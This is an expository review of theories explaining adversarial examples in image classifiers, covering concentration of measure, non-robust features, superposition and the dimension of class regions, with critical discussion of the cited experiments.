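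The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, proved in the 1970s, identifies the best shape for L2 distance. Among all sets with the same probability, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, grows the least. Only the direction perpendicular to the boundary matters, so the calculation involves a single normal variable. A half-space has a probability of 1 per cent when its boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Expanding it by 2.33 moves the boundary to the centre, and the expanded set covers half of all inputs. In the form that Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) use in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*,

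adversarial risk at radius ε ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(error rate) + ε ).

At radius 4.65, the risk is at least 99 per cent. Any other shape of error region is at least as bad for the defender. For example, if the errors lie in two opposite tails, each with probability 0.5 per cent, the boundaries are 2.58 from the centre, and an expansion of 2.33 covers 80 per cent of inputs.

The distance of 2.33 is the same in any number of dimensions, but a typical input lies about √n from the centre. With 3,072 coordinates, √n is about 55, so an attacker can reach an error half the time by moving a typical input 4 per cent of its length. With 150,528 coordinates, 0.6 per cent is enough. Greater accuracy helps only a little. If h is wrong on just one input in a million, the attacker has to move an input only 4.75, about twice as far.

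### Strings of bits and points on a sphere

Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar theorem for strings of n bits, all equally likely, where the distance is the number of bits flipped. The sets that grow least are now Hamming balls, which contain every string within a given number of flips of a central string. If the central string is all zeros, the ball contains the strings with the fewest 1s.

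A random string of n bits has n/2 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The strings in the error set, the 1 per cent with the fewest 1s, therefore have at least 2.33 × √n/2, or about 1.17√n, fewer than average. For strings of 10,000 bits, flipping 117 bits is enough to move half of all strings into the error set, and flipping 234 is enough to move 99 per cent. These figures hold for large n, and Diochnos and colleagues confirmed them by direct calculation at 10,000 bits. They also proved a slightly weaker bound for every n, in which moving half of all strings into the error set takes 1.52√n flips.

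Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, had already studied points spread evenly over a sphere. Among sets of the same size, a cap, the part of the sphere above some latitude, grows least when expanded by a given distance. So if a model misclassifies 1 per cent of the points, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so this cap starts about 2.33/√n above the equator. In 500 dimensions that is 0.10, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. The average distance from a point to the nearest error is therefore at most about 0.10, and this limit shrinks as the dimension grows.

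Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended these results to every concentrated distribution. A distribution is concentrated if every set with a noticeable probability, such as 1 per cent, lies close to almost all inputs.

### Why a perfect classifier escapes

The Gaussian, bit-string and sphere results all use the error-region definition and require an error rate above zero. If h is never wrong, its error region E is empty, and expanding an empty set leaves it empty. Only a perfect learner benefits from this exception, since even one error in a million inputs leaves a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples in the Gaussian case.

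A similar argument for the prediction-change definition applies even to perfect classifiers. Suppose h gives each of two labels to half of the Gaussian inputs. For each label, at least 99 per cent of inputs lie within distance 2.33 of an input with that label, so at least 98 per cent of inputs lie within 2.33 of an input that h labels differently. If h is perfect, though, the changed predictions are all correct. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a result of this kind in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, for inputs that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise.

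In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the more accurate classifiers are less robust. This does not contradict these theorems, because the example uses a different definition (corrupted instance), as Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019).

### Are images concentrated?

The theorems matter for images only if images are concentrated. They may not be, because the pixels in a photograph are not independent random numbers. If 1 per cent of all pictures looked nothing like the rest, for example, a classifier could be wrong on exactly those, and no small change would turn any other picture into one of them.

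Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a method to estimate this from data. They define intrinsic robustness as the best robustness that any classifier can have if its error rate is at least some fixed α. To calculate it, they look for the set with probability α that gains the least probability when expanded. They ignore labels in this search because, for any set, some classifier could be wrong exactly there. They search among unions of balls for L2 distance, and among sets that contain everything outside a collection of boxes for L∞ distance. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value if the number of shapes and the sample size increase together at suitable rates, although their search may miss the best set.

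In most settings, the sets they found grew far less than the error regions of the best robust networks. Prescott and his co-workers then repeated the search with half-spaces, whose distance to any input has an exact formula. On CIFAR-10 at L∞ radius 8/255, they estimated intrinsic robustness at above 93 per cent, compared with about 82 per cent by the earlier method.

On this estimate, concentration makes at most a 7 per cent adversarial risk unavoidable, including the classifier's ordinary mistakes. On the standard test at this radius, an ordinary network has a risk of 100 per cent, and MeanSparse, the best on the leaderboard, has 24.7 per cent. The standard test compares answers with the original labels, so its results are not strictly comparable with the estimate, but the gap is far too large for this difference to explain. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the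 main cause of adversarial examples in the datasets they studied.

Results on MNIST also indicate that concentration doesn't require errors to be as close as attacks find them. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set of digits that an attacker would find hard to reach, and found one with a probability of 1 per cent at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from all digits. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of only 1.36 to fool a network that was wrong on 0.5 per cent of digits.

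A rough calculation suggests why images differ from Gaussian noise. If the coordinates of a Gaussian distribution are correlated or have unequal variances, the distance of 2.33 has to be multiplied by the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation. If all the variation is spread equally over d directions, the attacker has to move an input by 2.33/√d of its typical distance from the centre, which is 4 per cent for 3,072 directions and 74 per cent for 10. The photographs in one CIFAR-10 class effectively vary in about 10 directions, so the impossibility theorem is much weaker for them.

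These estimates describe what some classifier could achieve, but it may be that no training method can find one whose errors lie in such a convenient place. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) accepts that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability, but argues that determining the true limit requires considering labels. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) questions how well a sample represents the whole distribution, and studies images from a generative model instead. Generated images have a known distribution, but Prescott and colleagues object that it may differ from the distribution of real images.

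### The linearity explanation

If the geometry of the data doesn't make networks fragile, the cause must lie in how networks use the data. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, which lets thousands of tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the success of attacks that take many steps is hard to explain this way. If a network were linear throughout the ball, further steps would not improve on the perturbation given by the first gradient. But on Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, the fast gradient sign method reached its target for only 51 per cent of images, while repeating the method in small steps reached it for all of them.

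Linearity alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. A linear classifier that relies on one strong feature can withstand large changes to every input. It becomes fragile when it also puts small weights on many other features, because an attacker can change all of them slightly and the effects add up. We still have to explain why training produces such weights.

Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that networks have adversarial examples because the decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data, along directions in which the data hardly vary. This tilt barely changes how the classifier labels ordinary inputs, so training for ordinary accuracy does little to correct it. On this view, the small weights the classifier places on those directions are useless, and a better training method could remove them without reducing accuracy.

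### Training on mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the patterns behind adversarial examples are useful. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from an input. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the true label, and robustly useful if it remains so after an attacker has changed the input within the allowed ball. They call useful features that are not robustly useful non-robust. The weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues are non-robust.

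To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a new label at random and used a gradient attack to alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label. They then stored the altered image with the new label, so a picture that people still see as a dog might be labeled "cat".

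They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. It classified about 63 per cent of them correctly. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and training on the original data gives about 95. What people see in the training images was unrelated to the labels, so the network must have learned from the small changes. What it learned also applies to unaltered images.

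In a second version, they replaced each label with the next one in the list, so that every dog got the label of the class after "dog". This test is harder because a network that learned to recognise the visible objects would label every test image wrongly. The new network still labelled about 44 per cent correctly. It had relied more on the non-robust features in the small changes than on the objects people see in the pictures.

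The finding also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses those features will fool both. The experiment doesn't prove that all adversarial examples work this way, because some of the perturbation in each training image may be specific to the first network and add nothing to what the second learns.

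A recent study of privacy provides further evidence that networks can classify well with features that mean nothing to people. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training to make the network rely on non-robust features. A separate network could identify the person in 84 per cent of reconstructions from an ordinary ResNet-152, but in only 6.5 per cent after this training. The training also made the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

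### Features that share directions

Ilyas and colleagues' explanation concerns the data, not how a network stores its features. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other, which is called superposition. When features overlap, activating one also changes the readings of others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that attackers might exploit this interference.

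For example, suppose an input contains four numbers, each measuring the evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence. A network has to pass this information through a layer with two dimensions. It gives classes 1 and 3 opposite directions along one axis, and classes 2 and 4 opposite directions along the other. The scores for classes 1 and 2 are then

z₁ = x₁ − x₃ and z₂ = x₂ − x₄.

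If the evidence for the four classes is 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, the scores are 1 and 0.8, and the network correctly predicts class 1. An attacker who raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.3 lowers z₁ to 0.7, and the network switches to class 2. Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the new prediction is wrong. With four dimensions, the network could read each number separately, and this attack would be impossible.

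In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on tasks like this one. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true label, which they could recompute. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. These networks were linear, which is further evidence that linearity alone doesn't cause adversarial examples.

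When the layer was smaller, they could predict the attacks. To push the answer from class j to class k, the best L2 perturbation is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where the matrix W maps the input to the middle layer and w_j is the direction from which the network reads class j. Each input value changes according to how far its own direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

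The arrangement of the directions also determined how well attacks transferred. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks on one network worked on another. When the data contained strong correlations between classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

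Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, then try to reconstruct them. If the features are rarely active, the network stores more of them, because interference between two features does harm only when at least one is active. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active to produce networks with different amounts of superposition, and the networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and the average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

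Both sets of experiments are less conclusive for larger networks. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, or measure it directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of active features. It rebuilt the outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Images altered by projected gradient descent activated about 351 of the autoencoder's features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for ordinary images. That fits their theory, but an autoencoder may need more features for any input unlike those it was trained on.

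Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers, whose class directions can be read from the final layer. They measured how well the overlaps between these directions predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the ten classes into 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 with 10 dimensions. It was also low, at 0.14, in a transformer with no narrow layer and light weight decay. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are still easy to fool, so interference between class directions can't be the main reason. Features in earlier layers may also interfere, but that is harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

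### Which features does robust training discard?

Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with non-robust features in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a preprint that uses the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis. Of the 100 features, 30 are strong and 70 are weak, and the weak ones stand for non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network discarded exactly the 70 weak features at every setting tested. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 at two of the four settings. Elimadi concludes that robust training removes non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

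The set-up makes this result almost inevitable. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, while the attack can change the input by about 1, a tenth of the input's average length. That is several times the size of any weak feature, so the attacker can overwhelm it, and a network loses little by ignoring features that small. Elimadi acknowledges that the division into strong and weak features only approximates the original idea, and that the explanation needs testing on real networks.

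### How much of image space looks like a cat

Salvatore and colleagues base another explanation on the images they made by changing random noise until a network confidently assigned it to a class. They call the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with such confidence the class's perceptual manifold. To measure in how many directions their samples from it vary, they use the participation ratio

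(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance in one of the principal directions. If 10 directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. With variances of 9 and 1 in two directions, it is 1.22.

By this measure, the samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while photographs of a single class vary in about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for the photographs. Across 18 networks, the dimension of the networks' samples fell as robust accuracy rose. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, it ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trend.

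Salvatore and colleagues infer that an ordinary network's "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, so every picture of something else is close to it. They support this with a model in which the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly twenty times the average of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed to change a CIFAR-10 photograph's label to a chosen one. In this model, high dimension alone doesn't bring the region close enough to explain such small changes.

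### Does the measurement reflect the network or the noise?

The samples start as noise, which varies in every direction. For N images of uniform noise with D values each, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million CIFAR-sized images, as in the study, that gives 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. The same formula gives about 130,800 for ImageNet-sized images, and Salvatore and colleagues report just over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The samples evidently moved so little that they kept the dimension of the noise.

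If the samples had started as photographs, their measured dimension would probably have been very different, perhaps nearer 10 than 3,060, even for the same network and class. A small change is enough to make an ordinary network classify almost any photograph as a cat, so the samples would still vary in much the same way as photographs.

The paper includes a control that starts from natural images, but reports only how far the samples moved. They moved slightly less than samples that started from noise, and the two distances were correlated across networks. This supports the claim that an ordinary network's regions are close to real images, which is the claim that matters for adversarial examples, but it doesn't test the claim about dimension.

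The robust networks provide a better control because their samples also began as noise but ended up with a much lower dimension, so the starting point doesn't fully determine the result. However, some of these networks needed changes to the search method, such as added noise or momentum. The dimension may also largely reflect how far the samples had to move, since samples that hardly move keep the dimension of the noise and those that move far can lose it. If so, the method itself partly produces the reported link between dimension and distance.

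In another control, Salvatore and colleagues gave CLIP, a network that matches images to text, a string of meaningless letters. The set of images that matched it had as high a dimension as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom". This could be because CLIP accepts a vast range of images for any text, or because the measurement mostly reflects the noise.

The term "dimension" is misleading here. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, so if it assigns an image to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence, it does the same for every image in a small ball around it. The region therefore has 3,072 dimensions in robust networks too. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, and they can spread in every direction even if the region they come from fills very little of the space.

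The study provides good evidence that, for ordinary networks, almost any image lies close to every class's region, and that robust training moves the regions further away. But this is nearly the same as saying that ordinary networks have adversarial examples and robust ones have fewer. The results give little reason to treat high dimension as the cause.

### Where the explanations conflict

Some of these explanations can all be true because they work at different levels. Linearity describes how small changes add up, non-robust features describe which patterns in the data the changes affect, and superposition describes how the network stores those patterns. The low dimension found in robust networks could also result from discarding non-robust features, since a network that ignores faint patterns becomes confident only after large, visible changes. Salvatore and colleagues disagree, arguing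 that losing a few features would not compress the whole region.

Researchers disagree most clearly about whether fragility comes from the data or from the network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature is non-robust because of how it relates to the labels, whichever network uses it. Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled images. In their view, the new network learns from the small changes because they activate overlapping combinations of useful features.

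Simple examples show that either problem can cause adversarial examples on its own. In the task with four classes, every input value reliably measures the evidence for its class, and the network fails only because it has too few dimensions. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier reads each feature directly, so there is no superposition, but it fails because it relies on weak features. Real networks may well have both problems, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

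The explanations also imply different trade-offs for eliminating adversarial examples. If useless weights are responsible, they can be removed without losing anything. If networks rely on useful but non-robust features, a robust network has to give up some accuracy, at least by the usual test. If the main cause is superposition, robustness requires either storing fewer features or building a larger network. Gorton and Lewis think this last trade-off is unavoidable if they are right, but testing that would require a way to reduce superposition in a full-sized network without changing anything else.
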